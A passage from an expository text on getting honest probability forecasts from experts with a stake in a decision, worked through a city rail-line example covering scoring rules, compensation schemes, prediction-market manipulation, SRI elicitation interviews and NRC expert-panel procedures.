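Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, tested the theory on 301 current and former university students in Burkina Faso. Participants reported a probability for each of 30 possible results of rolling two ten-sided dice by choosing a pair of payments from a table based on the quadratic rule. They could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9, for accuracy. Some participants would also receive a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the result occurred. Since the dice had known probabilities, there was little room for wishful thinking.

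Even without a bonus, risk-averse people should pull their reports towards 0.50, overstating probabilities below it and understating those above it, as Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012) show in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*. A bonus of 2,000 francs should lower that dividing point to 0.25, because a participant who reports 0.25 receives 3,750 francs in total whether or not the event happens. With a bonus of 8,000 francs, no report can make the total the same in both cases, so participants should understate every probability.

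The table gives the results for the simplest events. The last column is calculated from the curves that Armantier and Treich fitted to the answers.

| Bonus if the event happens | Predicted crossing point | Observed crossing point | Typical report when the true probability is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 2,000 francs | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 8,000 francs | None | 0.39 | 0.64 |

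The bonuses lowered the reports, as predicted, but by much less than the theory implied. They had the most effect on likely events and no obvious effect on the least likely ones.

Paying more for accuracy made the reports worse. In another version of the task, with no bonus, participants could earn up to 40,000 francs, slightly more than a graduate's typical starting monthly salary. The fitted curve for that group gives a report of 0.61 for an event with a probability of 0.80. When the payments were imaginary, the curve gives 0.78, but individual answers were more scattered. Real money seems to have made people more careful and more anxious to avoid a bad result.

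An expert can also create a stake by betting on the event. Suppose the shopkeeper can place a bet that wins h for every unit staked. The shopkeeper will keep adding to the bet until p × h × m₁ = (1 − p) × m₀. Combining this with the condition for the best report gives

r = 1/(1 + h).

The formula for the report no longer contains the credence p. At even odds, where h is 1, the shopkeeper reports 0.50 over a range of credences and adjusts the bet instead. Armantier and Treich offered side bets to two groups, who bet more on likely events and reported lower probabilities for them than people who could not bet. Their reports still rose with the true probability. A city that didn't know about an expert's investments could easily miss this distortion.

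### Why the city can't simply correct for it

If the city knew that the shopkeeper had halved the odds, it could double them and recover the probability of 0.40. But the city would have to know the shopkeeper's attitude to risk and wealth in each case. Armantier and Treich cite a 1995 proof by Karni and Safra that no payment scheme of this general kind can guarantee unbiased answers when the expert's stakes are hidden, even if the analyst knows the expert's utility function. Nau describes a similar problem with betting, where the odds a person accepts reflect the product of probability and marginal utility.

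*Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality* (Schlag and van der Weele, 2013) proves that no fixed schedule of money payments can work for every attitude to risk, but that paying in chances of winning a prize works in theory. Schwardmann and colleagues paid debaters this way, and the debaters had no financial stake in the facts they were asked about.

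The shopkeeper has a stake, and a prize is worth more to them when the shop is doing badly. With logarithmic utility, a prize of 50 adds 0.22 to their utility if the trains are busy and 0.41 if they are empty. The shopkeeper would report 0.27, hardly better than the 0.25 under small money payments. Kadane and colleagues likewise found that a stake can distort answers given under lottery procedures. The lottery method would work if the shop's profits also came as chances of winning the same prize, but no city can arrange that.

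Some stakes don't involve money. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* notes that people may exaggerate their chances of doing well at a task because they enjoy thinking well of themselves or want others to. A planner who designed the line might therefore have reason both to raise the forecast out of pride and to lower it as insurance, and the city couldn't tell which motive was stronger.

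### A stake in the decision

The contractor's forecaster has a simpler motive. Suppose the forecaster receives a private gain of b if the city builds, however many people ride. To leave out hedging, suppose too that the forecaster values every dollar equally. Reporting r instead of the true credence p lowers the expected accuracy payment by

k(r − p)².

If the forecaster knows that the city will build when the report exceeds 1/3, the smallest lie that changes the decision is a number just above 1/3. The forecaster gains from this lie when k(1/3 − p)² is less than b, or equivalently when 1/3 − p is less than √(b/k). In general, the forecaster gains from a lie that changes the decision if it is smaller than √(b/k).

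Suppose the forecaster will get a $50,000 bonus if the line goes ahead, and the city sets k at $10,000. A forecaster with a credence of 0.25 gives up only $69 of expected payment by reporting just over 1/3. To make this lie unprofitable, k would have to be at least 144 times the bonus, or $7.2 million. The city could subtract a fixed sum so that an honest forecaster earned nothing on average, but one who reported 0.25 would then owe $2.7 million if ridership was high and receive $900,000 if it was low. Few people would accept those terms, and anyone risk-averse would have a new reason to distort the report.

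Even then, a forecaster with a credence of 0.30 would lie, because the penalty shrinks with the square of the lie's size. Smaller lies also do less harm. If the rail line's payoffs are in millions of dollars, the city loses an expected $150d million if it builds when the forecaster's true credence is d below the threshold. The worst expected loss from a profitable lie is therefore $150√(b/k) million. To limit that loss to $1 million, the city would have to set k at about $1.1 billion, many times what a successful line is worth.

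Boutilier points out that a decision maker can weaken the incentive to lie by keeping the decision rule secret. The forecaster then expects the chance of building to rise gradually with the report. Let s be the rate at which the expected private gain grows as the report rises. The forecaster chooses r to maximise

sr − k(r − p)²,

which gives

r = p + s/(2k).

Suppose k is $250,000 and the forecaster thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With a bonus of $50,000, s is also $50,000, and the forecaster reports 0.10 more than their true credence. If the threshold were public, the forecaster would profit from exaggerating by up to 0.45 to reach it. Secrecy makes the largest lies smaller, but it also leads people to exaggerate when they would otherwise have been honest. For example, someone with a credence of 0.60 would have no reason to exaggerate if they knew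 the threshold was 1/3, but reports 0.70 when it is secret.

Keeping the threshold secret also works only if the forecaster can't guess it. If a forecaster with a credence of 0.25 knows the threshold is between 0.25 and 0.45, reporting 0.45 guarantees the bonus and costs them only $10,000. An AI debater rewarded for both accuracy and winning would face a similar trade-off.

### Cancelling the private gain

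Boutilier's compensation rule removes the forecaster's reason to lie, rather than offering a reward large enough to outweigh it. The city works out what the forecaster would gain from each option, then pays them the difference between the gain from their favourite option and the gain from the one it chooses.

| City's decision | Forecaster's private gain | Compensation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
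| Build | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Do not build | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The forecaster now gets the same amount whatever the city decides, which removes the reason to lie but gives no reason to be careful. The city therefore adds an accuracy payment using the quadratic rule. Since that payment no longer has to outweigh the bonus, k can be small. If the forecaster's gain also depends on ridership, the city can compensate for the actual gain after seeing the outcome. The city can also keep its threshold secret, as long as the forecaster can check afterwards which option the city chose.

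Boutilier proved that a payment rule makes honest reporting the expert's best choice only if the payment equals a proper score minus the expert's private gain from the decision. Many different proper scores can be used. The version in the table is the cheapest one that never leaves the forecaster worse off for taking part, whatever they expect the city to do without their advice. Charging the forecaster $50,000 when the city builds and paying nothing when it doesn't would cost the city less, but a forecaster who expected the city to build anyway would refuse to take part.

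Paying $50,000 is cheap if it prevents an expected loss of $12.5 million. But if the city had to compensate the contractor for a lost profit of $20 million, the compensation would cost more than the bad decision it was meant to prevent. Boutilier therefore recommends using experts who have little stake in the decision, whose interests are close to the decision maker's, or who can be required to give a forecast, as some employees can. A council might also struggle to justify paying a contractor's employee for a railway it had decided not to build.

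The city must also know how much the forecaster would gain. It can't simply ask, because a forecaster who claimed a larger bonus would receive more compensation. Suppose the city knows only that the bonus is between $40,000 and $60,000, and compensates for $50,000. If the true figure is $60,000, the forecaster still gains $10,000 when the city builds. With k at $250,000, the forecaster could then profit from lying by up to 0.20, compared with 0.49 without compensation.

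More generally, suppose the decision maker knows the expert's gain from every option and outcome to within a range of width δ. Boutilier shows that the expert can then gain at most 2δ by lying, or at most δ if the decision maker always uses the same point in each range, such as the midpoint. The decision maker can reduce the damage further by making the accuracy payment more sensitive to lies near the threshold, since only lies that cross it change the decision.

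### Giving the expert a share of the result

These calculations assume, unrealistically, that the city will learn about demand even if it doesn't build. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an option, predicts its outcome, and is paid according to what happens when the decision maker follows the recommendation.

Rewarding accuracy alone can then corrupt the recommendation, because the scoring rule itself can give the adviser a stake in the decision. Suppose an adviser with no other stake puts the probability of high ridership at 0.50. Building would be worth an expected $25 million to the city, but the adviser's best forecast would score only 0.75 on average under the quadratic rule with k set to 1. If the adviser instead recommends not building and correctly predicts that the city will neither gain nor lose anything, the adviser scores a perfect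 1.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a payment scheme that avoids this problem must amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. If the city sells shares at gradually rising prices, the adviser will keep buying until the next share costs more than they think it is worth, so the purchases reveal the payoff the adviser expects. The rail example has only two possible levels of ridership, so an expected payoff of $25 million implies a probability of 0.50. With more levels, many forecasts would imply the same expected payoff, and Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no scheme can strictly reward the expert for revealing which one is right without distorting the recommendation.

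Their model doesn't include a private bonus, but one is easy to add. Suppose the contractor's forecaster receives 1 per cent of whatever the city gains and pays 1 per cent of whatever it loses. With a credence of 0.25, persuading the city to build costs the forecaster an expected $125,000, far more than the $50,000 bonus. The forecaster profits from lying only when the city's expected loss is below $5 million, which happens when the credence is between 0.30 and 1/3. A 5 per cent share would lower that limit to $1 million, giving the city the same protection that required k to be $1.1 billion.

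The share works better because its penalty is proportional to the harm done. Under the quadratic rule, a lie that is half as large costs the liar only a quarter as much. However, a forecaster with a 5 per cent share would owe $2.5 million if the line failed. Most employees couldn't pay that, and a risk-averse one might advise against a good line. Giving the forecaster a share of the gains but not the losses would encourage them to recommend building too often. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that when there are several experts, the city should not let any of them bet against the project, because that person would profit from bad advice.

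### Interested traders in prediction markets

The city could also consult a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if ridership is high. Traders often treat the price as a probability, so a price of 40 cents suggests a 40 per cent chance of high ridership. The contractor could try to raise the price by buying contracts for more than they are worth.

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that a manipulator might make the market more accurate. In their model, the other traders don't know exactly what price the manipulator wants, but they allow for the average target, so it has no effect on the price. Greater uncertainty about the target can increase accuracy, because better-informed people can profit from someone who trades for reasons unrelated to the evidence, and so have more reason to study the question.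 *Rah Price Manipulators* welcomes wealthy manipulators for this reason.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that markets can resist manipulation. In a 2006 laboratory experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, other traders anticipated the manipulators' biased orders, and prices stayed accurate. Historical attempts to manipulate real markets had only brief effects.

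A larger experiment, reported in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025), was less encouraging. In each of 817 markets on Manifold, a website where traders could donate their winnings to charity, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly chose to raise the price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 or leave it alone. Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. A follow-up in markets using a currency that traders could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results. Markets with more traders, or with a matching market on another site, were harder to manipulate.

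This is consistent with Hanson and Oprea, whose argument relies on well-informed traders with enough money to correct the price. But a market on one city's railway would probably have few such traders. Traders may also assume that a higher price reflects new information. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates this problem with one wealthy, biased trader among others who partly follow the price. In the rail example, a lasting rise of 5 points could move a price of 0.30 past the threshold.

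Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, analysed 173.7 million trades on Polymarket, a large prediction market site, and compared them with news reports. They divided the cost of moving a price by 5 points by the chance that the news would quote the market within a week. The result was about $0.7 million to $1.0 million for both obscure and prominent markets, because obscure ones are cheaper to move but journalists rarely quote them. This suggests that a company with a large contract at stake could afford to try to buy news coverage this way, though it doesn't show that anyone has. The company would need less money if the city itself was watching an obscure market.

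A trader can also change the event instead of the forecast. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* examines very short-term contracts on an asset's price, where contract holders trade the asset itself just before the contract pays out. Someone who had bet on high ridership could give away train tickets during the week the city counted passengers.

Compensation is difficult to combine with a market. In one common design, each forecaster pays the previous one for the right to change the estimate, so the organiser pays only the last. Boutilier found that this saving disappears when the forecasters have a stake in the decision, because the organiser's costs then grow with their number.

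### When the expert believes the wrong number

None of these payments corrects a sincere mistake. If the forecaster believes 0.40 when the evidence supports 0.25, reporting 0.40 maximizes the expected payment under the quadratic rule by the forecaster's own estimate, however large k is. Compensating the forecaster for the lost bonus changes nothing, because the bonus was not the reason for the report. The forecaster would also accept a 1 per cent share in the line, expecting to make $100,000, although the expected result at 0.25 is a loss of $125,000.

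Larger rewards may not help either, since a tenfold increase in the prize did not reduce the gap in debaters' factual beliefs. A market offers some protection, because other traders can bet against one person's mistake. It offers much less if most people who know about railways, and are therefore most likely to trade, are too optimistic for the same reason.

Regular scoring may still help by showing people their mistakes. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller quote Prelec's warning that, without an outside standard, even well-meaning people can deceive themselves and become overconfident. But a rail forecaster may wait a decade for the first score.

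## Questioning one expert so that a stake shows

Payments can't correct a wrong number that an expert sincerely believes, but a careful interview sometimes can. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) describes the interview method that analysts at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) used to obtain probabilities. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Stael von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) divides the method into five stages. The analyst explores the expert's interests, defines the quantity, draws out what the expert knows, asks for probabilities and checks them. An interview usually takes 30 to 90 minutes, and in about half of cases the first three stages take longer than the questions about probability.

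SRI's analysts developed the method through consulting work, with advice from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who studied cognitive biases. The method has therefore long been used in practice, but there is little experimental evidence on how it works with experts who have a stake in the decision.

### What the expert stands to gain

The analyst first explains what the forecast is for, then asks openly what the expert might gain or lose from the answer and how other people might misuse it. The SRI manual describes several motives to look for. A project manager may forecast high performance to keep a project's funding. A sales manager may forecast low sales so that actual sales look good by comparison. Some experts hide their doubts because they think someone in their position ought to know the answer.

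Many experts worry that their employer will turn a forecast into a target. The analyst can explain that a probability doesn't commit anyone to a result. If the expert is partly responsible for the outcome, the analyst also asks about things the expert can't control, such as what competitors will do.

The manual includes an interview closely modelled on a real one, with the product and numbers disguised. A company is deciding whether to launch a machine called THETA. The analyst, Charles Steel, asks Ed Smallcastle in marketing to forecast yearly sales once the market has matured. Smallcastle wants management to approve the machine, which gives him a reason to forecast high sales. But he also built his reputation as a salesman by beating his own estimates, so he likes to give a number he is sure he can reach. An analyst who knew only that he supported the project might have corrected his forecast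 in the wrong direction.

The manual advises analysts to explain why the quantity matters to the decision, because experts cooperate more when they see the point of the questions. This is risky when the expert has a stake, because a contractor's forecaster could learn from the explanation which way to skew the estimate and how far. Steel finished drawing Smallcastle's curve before telling him that the decision depended mostly on the range from 400 to 1,000 sales. A city could similarly tell its forecaster that ridership matters without revealing that the threshold is 1/3.

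### Defining the quantity

Next, the analyst defines the quantity precisely, because a vague question lets an expert with a stake choose a convenient meaning without saying anything false. The definition must pass the "clairvoyant test", which means that someone who could see the future should be able to give the answer without asking what the question means. "The price of wheat in 1980" fails because the clairvoyant would need to know which wheat, which exchange and which day. "Will ridership be high?" also fails, so the city could instead ask whether the line will carry at least 10,000 passengers on an average weekday in its third full year.

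Smallcastle's forecast seemed pessimistic partly because of how he defined sales. He first gave 2,000 as a very high figure for yearly sales. Steel then discovered that Smallcastle was counting only customers who would use the machine for accounting, because he didn't think management would approve the project based on unproven markets. When Steel asked him to include every kind of customer, he raised the figure to 3,000.

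Steel also told Smallcastle to assume that the machine worked as specified and that the sales force fully supported it. Such assumptions make it easier to answer without worrying about blame, but the analyst has to account for them later. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of high ridership at 0.40 if the rail line opens on time with a full service, and at 0.10 if it doesn't. If the chance of opening that way is 0.70, the overall probability is

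0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.31.

This is below the threshold of 1/3. If the city forgot the assumption and used 0.40, it would build the line by mistake, even though the forecaster had been honest.

### Imagining that the forecast was wrong

In the third stage, the analyst tries to bring out evidence that the expert may have overlooked. The analyst asks how similar projects turned out, which is a version of the outside view. Smallcastle said that sales of past products had ranged from a tenth of the forecast to four times the forecast.

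The analyst then asks the expert to imagine that an extreme result has happened and to explain it. People find this fairly easy even when they thought the result unlikely, and their explanations bring other evidence to mind. Steel asked Smallcastle to suppose that THETA had sold fewer than 500 units. Smallcastle at first insisted that it could still sell 500, but when pressed for one specific story, he described a small sales team, a faulty timing device and a high price. An analyst could ask a rail forecaster to imagine that the trains are nearly empty ten years from now and explain why, and the forecaster might think of remote working or a new bus route.

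The analyst should also ask for stories about success. People tend to think an event is more likely after hearing a coherent account of how it could happen, so asking only about failure could make an honest forecast too low. An analyst who disliked the rail line might do this without noticing.

The best evidence that considering the other side can reduce motivational bias comes from a 1997 experiment with the motorcycle case. Babcock and colleagues warned some of the students that people in a dispute often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and asked them to list those weaknesses before negotiating.

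| | Pairs | Average gap between predicted awards | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 26 | $21,783 | 9 (35%) |
| Listed weaknesses in their own case | 23 | $4,674 | 1 (4%) |

Listing weaknesses was associated with a 79 per cent smaller gap. The list probably mattered more than the warning, since telling students about the bias had not helped in earlier work. But this was one experiment with 49 pairs of students, and the real benefit may be smaller. When Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the 1995 mock trial, they found a bias only about half as large as the original.

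A smaller gap also doesn't prove that each student became more accurate. If listing weaknesses had made both sides much too pessimistic, the motorcyclists would have predicted lower awards than the drivers. The average gap stayed in the usual direction, so it showed no sign of so large an overcorrection. A city interviewing a single forecaster has no opposing forecast for comparison, so it could more easily miss an overcorrection.

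In the debating tournaments, by contrast, an hour of hearing the other side barely reduced the bias. The debaters spent that hour defending their position, whereas the students had to look for problems with their own. Finding a weakness yourself may be more persuasive than hearing an opponent point it out, though neither experiment compared the two.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt wrote in 2015 that, apart from scoring rules, nobody had tested the techniques analysts use against motivational bias. The motorcycle experiment is at least a partial exception, although it tested litigants predicting an award rather than experts stating probabilities. Other studies of the same general technique dealt with cognitive biases. *Testing best practices to reduce the overconfidence bias in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Ferretti, Guney and colleagues, 2016) cites a 1980 experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein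 and Fischhoff in which people became less overconfident after listing arguments against their answers. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite work by Chapman and Johnson in which thinking of reasons against an initial number reduced anchoring.

### Asking for a probability with bets

SRI's analysts preferred to obtain the probabilities with a probability wheel, a disk with an orange sector and a blue sector. The expert chooses between two imaginary bets with the same prize. One pays if the event happens, and the other pays if a spin of the wheel lands on orange. The analyst changes the size of the orange sector until the expert has no preference. If the wheel is then 25 per cent orange, the expert's probability for the event is 0.25.

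For a quantity such as yearly sales, the analyst repeats this for five to ten values, in no obvious order. The analyst plots the answers out of the expert's sight, because an expert who saw the graph might choose later answers to fit a smooth curve. At the end, the analyst shows the expert the curve and offers new pairs of bets that should be equally attractive if the curve is right.

Smallcastle's stake became obvious when Steel offered him a bet that paid if sales were below 800. He disliked the bet, and said he wouldn't mind such a low target but management might not approve the machine. Steel then asked him to imagine that he had been promoted to another part of the company and was only watching. Smallcastle agreed, and settled on a probability of about 20 per cent.

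By the end of the interview, he had raised his probability of selling fewer than 500 machines, the break-even point, from 5 per cent to 7 or 8 per cent. He had also lowered his probability of selling more than 3,000 from 10 per cent to less than 5 per cent. The example doesn't include the machine's actual sales, so we can't tell whether the new forecast was better.

### Testing the bets

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend offering experts bets against the outcome they hope for. Suppose a rail forecaster gives a median of 12,000 passengers a day, meaning that ridership is equally likely to be above or below that number. The analyst offers an imaginary $1,000 for correctly guessing whether ridership will be above or below it. If the forecaster would rather bet on "below", 12,000 is too high to be their median, and the analyst asks them to lower it until both sides seem equally good.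 The bet may help by getting the forecaster to think about winning money instead of defending the project. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that most experts prefer one side and are then easily persuaded to move the median.

Ferretti and colleagues tested this on 110 students in Turin, who estimated quantities such as the area of Italy. Some students stated a median directly. Others gave probabilities for set values, and the researchers calculated a median from their answers.

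| How the researchers obtained the median | Answers | Student preferred one side | Then moved closer to the truth | Then moved further away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student stated it | 433 | 180 (42%) | 106 (59%) | 57 (32%) |
| Calculated from probabilities | 391 | 215 (55%) | 95 (44%) | 96 (45%) |

The remaining students who preferred a side made no change. The bets were good at revealing that an answer didn't match what a student would bet on, but much less good at making the answer more accurate. Of the 824 answers, 24 per cent moved closer to the truth and 19 per cent further away. The improvement came entirely from students who had stated the median themselves.

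The experiment also tested two ways to widen the range of values that students considered possible. Some students imagined a bet in which they would lose €100 if the truth fell below their lowest estimate and win €1 otherwise, and then a similar bet about their highest estimate. A student should refuse the bet if the chance of losing is more than about 1 per cent. Other students tried to explain how the truth could lie outside their range. The explanations led to more revisions than the bets, but neither method helped much. About half the true values fell outside ranges that should have contained 90 per cent of them.

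These students had no reason to want Italy to be large or small, so the experiment tested whether the bets reduce overconfidence, not motivational bias. *Testing the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques to Reduce Overprecision* also concerns ranges that are too narrow. A bet might work better on an expert whose hopes have consistently pushed the median in one direction, because the analyst would know which way to expect the correction. It might work worse if the expert is attached to the answer. Finding out would require a test on people with a stake.

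### Why a determined liar can pass

An imaginary bet does not deter someone from lying on purpose. A forecaster who believes 0.25 but wants the city to hear 0.40 can claim to have no preference when the wheel is 40 per cent orange. Even a real bet would be a weak deterrent. With a $1,000 prize, betting on high ridership instead of a wheel set at 1/3 would cost this forecaster an expected $83, which is trivial next to a $50,000 bonus.

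Asking many questions makes lying harder, because all the answers have to fit the same false forecast. But a careful liar can imagine a more optimistic colleague and answer as that colleague would, so consistent answers are poor evidence of honesty. Stael von Holstein and Matheson acknowledge that analysts can't measure honesty separately, because a bias they discover could be motivational, cognitive or both.

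The bets are more useful with someone like Smallcastle, who had mixed up what he expected with what he wanted management to hear. The forecaster in the earlier example has evidence that supports 0.25, believes 0.32 and tells the city 0.40. If the forecaster exaggerates out of habit, the bets might bring the report down to 0.32, which is below the threshold. If the exaggeration is deliberate, the interview might correct the forecaster's private belief to 0.25 and still leave the report at 0.40.

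Montibeller and von Winterfeldt suggest using bets to counter wishful thinking and excessive caution about harms. For choice desirability bias, which is the contractor's problem, they instead suggest consulting several experts and stakeholders, and using incentives and accountability.

### Splitting the question into parts

Decomposition means asking about the parts of a forecast separately and then combining the answers. An expert may find it harder to shade the parts if their effect on the decision is less obvious. Suppose ridership depends largely on whether developers finish a housing estate near the stations. The forecaster gives the estate a probability of 0.50, and gives high ridership a probability of 0.40 if they finish it and 0.10 if they don't. The combined probability is

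0.50 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.25.

The city can compare the first number with the developers' past record, or get that number from a housing official with no stake in the railway. It can also ask the forecaster to justify each of the other two numbers. With only a single figure of 0.25 or 0.40, the city would have less to check.

But an expert who biases every answer in the same direction can still change the decision. Raising the three probabilities to 0.60, 0.50 and 0.15 gives a combined probability of 0.36, which is above the threshold, though none of the three rises by more than 0.10. It is also hard to hide the purpose of the questions from someone who knows the project, because any rail forecaster can see that more housing near the stations means more passengers.

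The way an analyst divides a question into possibilities can also introduce bias, because people tend to spread probability too evenly across the possibilities they see. If an analyst lists three ways for ridership to be low and only one for it to be high, an expert may start near one quarter for each and not adjust enough. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt suggest ranking the possibilities first and then judging how much more likely one is than another.

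Decomposition can also take a lot of time. The SRI manual gives the example of three quantities with three possible values each. The expert has to provide three sets of probabilities if the quantities are unrelated, but 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 sets if each depends on the ones before it.

To counter both wishful thinking and excessive caution, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend decomposing the estimate and giving a realistic estimate for each part. They cite no experiment showing that decomposition reduces either bias. It seems most useful when the city can check some of the parts against records or ask someone else about them.

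### Accountability for the reasoning

Experts are accountable when they expect to explain their forecasts to someone who can question them. For example, a city might ask its forecaster to submit a list of comparable rail lines before the council votes, with a reason for leaving out any obvious ones. A forecaster who planned to pick only busy lines would then risk embarrassment. Even if the forecaster had picked those lines sincerely, a reviewer might notice the missing lines.

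Experts' estimates depend partly on what they have to answer for and to whom. Smallcastle's employer had rewarded him for beating his estimates, which gave him a reason to keep them low. When Steel asked about the chance of selling more than 3,000 machines, Smallcastle first refused to commit to such a number and then said, "Anything my boss is behind, I'm behind." A contractor's forecaster who answers mainly to the contractor may feel similar pressure to give a high figure.

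Holding an expert responsible for a single result can also be unfair, because bad luck can make an honest forecast look wrong. Asking the expert to defend the evidence and the reasoning that led from it to the number is more sensible. It also fits better with the first stage of the interview, in which the analyst tries to stop the expert worrying about blame.

Accountability is one of the few remedies that Montibeller and von Winterfeldt suggest for choice desirability bias, but their review includes no test of whether it works. Researchers could promise forecasters a bonus if a project goes ahead and require only some of them to defend their reasoning to a neutral reviewer. Comparing both groups' forecasts with those of people offered no bonus would show how much of the bias the requirement removed.

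## Choosing experts, dividing roles and correcting interested estimates

A careful interview may fail to catch a determined liar or correct a sincere expert's mistaken estimate. The city therefore also needs protections that don't depend on the expert's candor. The simplest is to keep people with a stake in the decision off the panel.

### Excluding interested experts or balancing them

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) mostly takes this approach when it needs expert judgments for safety decisions. Under its *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024), staff should avoid experts who work for, or receive substantial support from, a company that holds or wants a licence, unless nobody else has their knowledge. Experts must disclose possible conflicts up front. The guidance repeats older advice that a professional opinion can also be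 a conflict if no evidence would change it. An engineer who has wanted more trains since college could have this kind of conflict, regardless of employer.

Excluding people with a stake may remove those who know the most. Suppose the contractor's engineer knows the rail corridor well and gives estimates that have a standard deviation of only 0.05 but average 0.10 too high. An academic with no stake is right on average but knows less, so the academic's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.15. The engineer's typical error (the root mean square) is smaller, at 0.11 compared with 0.15. But if the errors follow a bell curve and the threshold is 1/3, the engineer's estimates are more dangerous when the line is a bad idea.

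| Probability the evidence supports | Right decision | Chance the engineer's estimate leads to the wrong one | Chance the academic's does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Do not build | 63% | 29% |
| 0.45 | Build | Almost 0% | 22% |

The city doesn't know in advance which row applies. If it already suspects that the line is a poor investment, it has more reason to prefer the academic.

Excluding experts with a stake may also do less harm than it seems to. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) report in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that research has found no correlation between experts' credentials or their colleagues' recommendations and the quality of their judgments about uncertain facts. The contractor's most senior engineer may therefore not be the best forecaster. The city can still ask the engineer for ticket data and surveys without asking for a probability.

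The alternative is to include experts with opposing interests. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend using several experts with different points of view to counter wishful thinking and some other motivational biases. Suppose a supporter and an opponent of the line both believe the probability is 0.25, which is what the evidence supports. If the supporter reports 0.40 and the opponent reports 0.10, their biases cancel and the average is 0.25. But if the opponent reports 0.20, the average is 0.30. The city still makes the right decision, but its estimate is much closer to the threshold. If it adds another supporter who reports 0.40, the average is exactly 1/3.

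With one expert on each side, the error in the average is half the difference between the two biases. The city can't work out that difference from the reports, since 0.40 and 0.20 could come from two honest people with different evidence. Experts also have a reason to exaggerate more if they know the city will average their answers. A supporter who expects the opponent to report 0.20 can get the average over the threshold by reporting 0.48.

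Taking the median, or middle answer, protects the city from a single extreme report. If four neutral experts report 0.25 and the contractor reports 0.90, the mean is 0.38 but the median is still 0.25. But the median gives no protection if most of the panel leans the same way. Hanea and colleagues report that 5 to 12 people are enough for a fairly stable average, but a larger panel of rail enthusiasts would make the estimate more stable without removing their shared bias.

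### Separating advocates from evaluators

A city can also listen to interested experts without letting them set the final probability. American nuclear regulators have developed detailed rules for doing this in earthquake hazard studies. In the 1980s, the results of two major studies of nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States differed significantly. The NRC, the Department of Energy and an industry research institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend how such studies should use experts. The committee's guidelines appeared in 1997, and the NRC published its *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* in 2018.

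The 2018 guidelines give each participant a defined role.

| Role | What the person does | What the person may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Proponent expert | Argues for a particular model and defends it against challenges | Help decide how much weight each model gets |
| Resource expert | Explains a set of data and its flaws | Argue for a particular model |
| Evaluator | Weighs all the models and produces the final estimate of the hazard | Favour their own model |
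| Peer reviewer | Checks that the evaluators considered the evidence and justified their choices | Take over the technical judgments |
| Sponsor | Pays for the study and observes the workshops | Intervene in the technical work |

If the city copied this system, the contractor's engineer and opponents of the line would each present a ridership model at a workshop. A team with no stake would question both sides and then set the probability. The engineer could still leave out bad news, but the opponents would have a reason to mention it.

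The team would also have to explain its choices in writing and defend a draft to the reviewers. Under the NRC's guidelines, the team's leader must deal with any evaluator who is repeatedly partial and remove anyone who can't or won't change.

The NRC also recognises that evaluators may be influenced by the result the sponsor needs. A sponsor may already have chosen a reactor design that regulators have approved for a certain level of shaking, which could tempt evaluators to keep the estimated hazard below that level. The NRC therefore recommends presenting early results as ratios to a reference value, so that evaluators can see which assumptions matter most but not whether the plant would pass. Similarly, the city could show its evaluators that a competing bus route would cut the probability of high ridership by a fifth, without revealing whether the probability would then be below 1/3.

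A conflict of interest does not automatically disqualify someone from a SSHAC study, but the NRC recommends recording it. The NRC's 2024 guidance is stricter about conflicts, perhaps because it gives proponents more power. In a SSHAC study, proponents only argue for a model. Under the 2024 guidance, they question each other's reasoning and then state the probabilities themselves, and separate "integrators" combine their answers. An engineer with a stake in the decision could do more harm in that role.

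Both documents allow one person to play more than one role. In 2018, the NRC reported good experiences with evaluators who temporarily argued for their own models. Some revealed weaknesses in their models or even recommended against using them. But in 2024, it warned that people find it hard to switch roles completely. The debating experiments support this warning, since debaters' factual beliefs still leaned towards their assigned side the next day. If the city can afford it, it should use different people for different roles.

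There is little evidence on how much separating roles improves estimates. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a SSHAC study has captured the full range of defensible views. It relies on the procedure and the peer reviewers instead.

The 2018 guidelines also describe motivational biases as deliberate attempts to affect the outcome, which leaves out self-persuasion. For unintentional biases, they recommend telling experts about them and encouraging experts to resist them. That advice looks optimistic, since telling students about bias did not help them in the motorcycle case. The better reason to expect SSHAC's system to work is that the people who set the final number have less to gain from it.

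### Disclosing a conflict of interest

If the city can't avoid relying on an interested expert, it can require the expert to disclose the conflict so that listeners can discount the advice. But in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), disclosure led advisers to exaggerate more, and listeners did not discount the advice enough.

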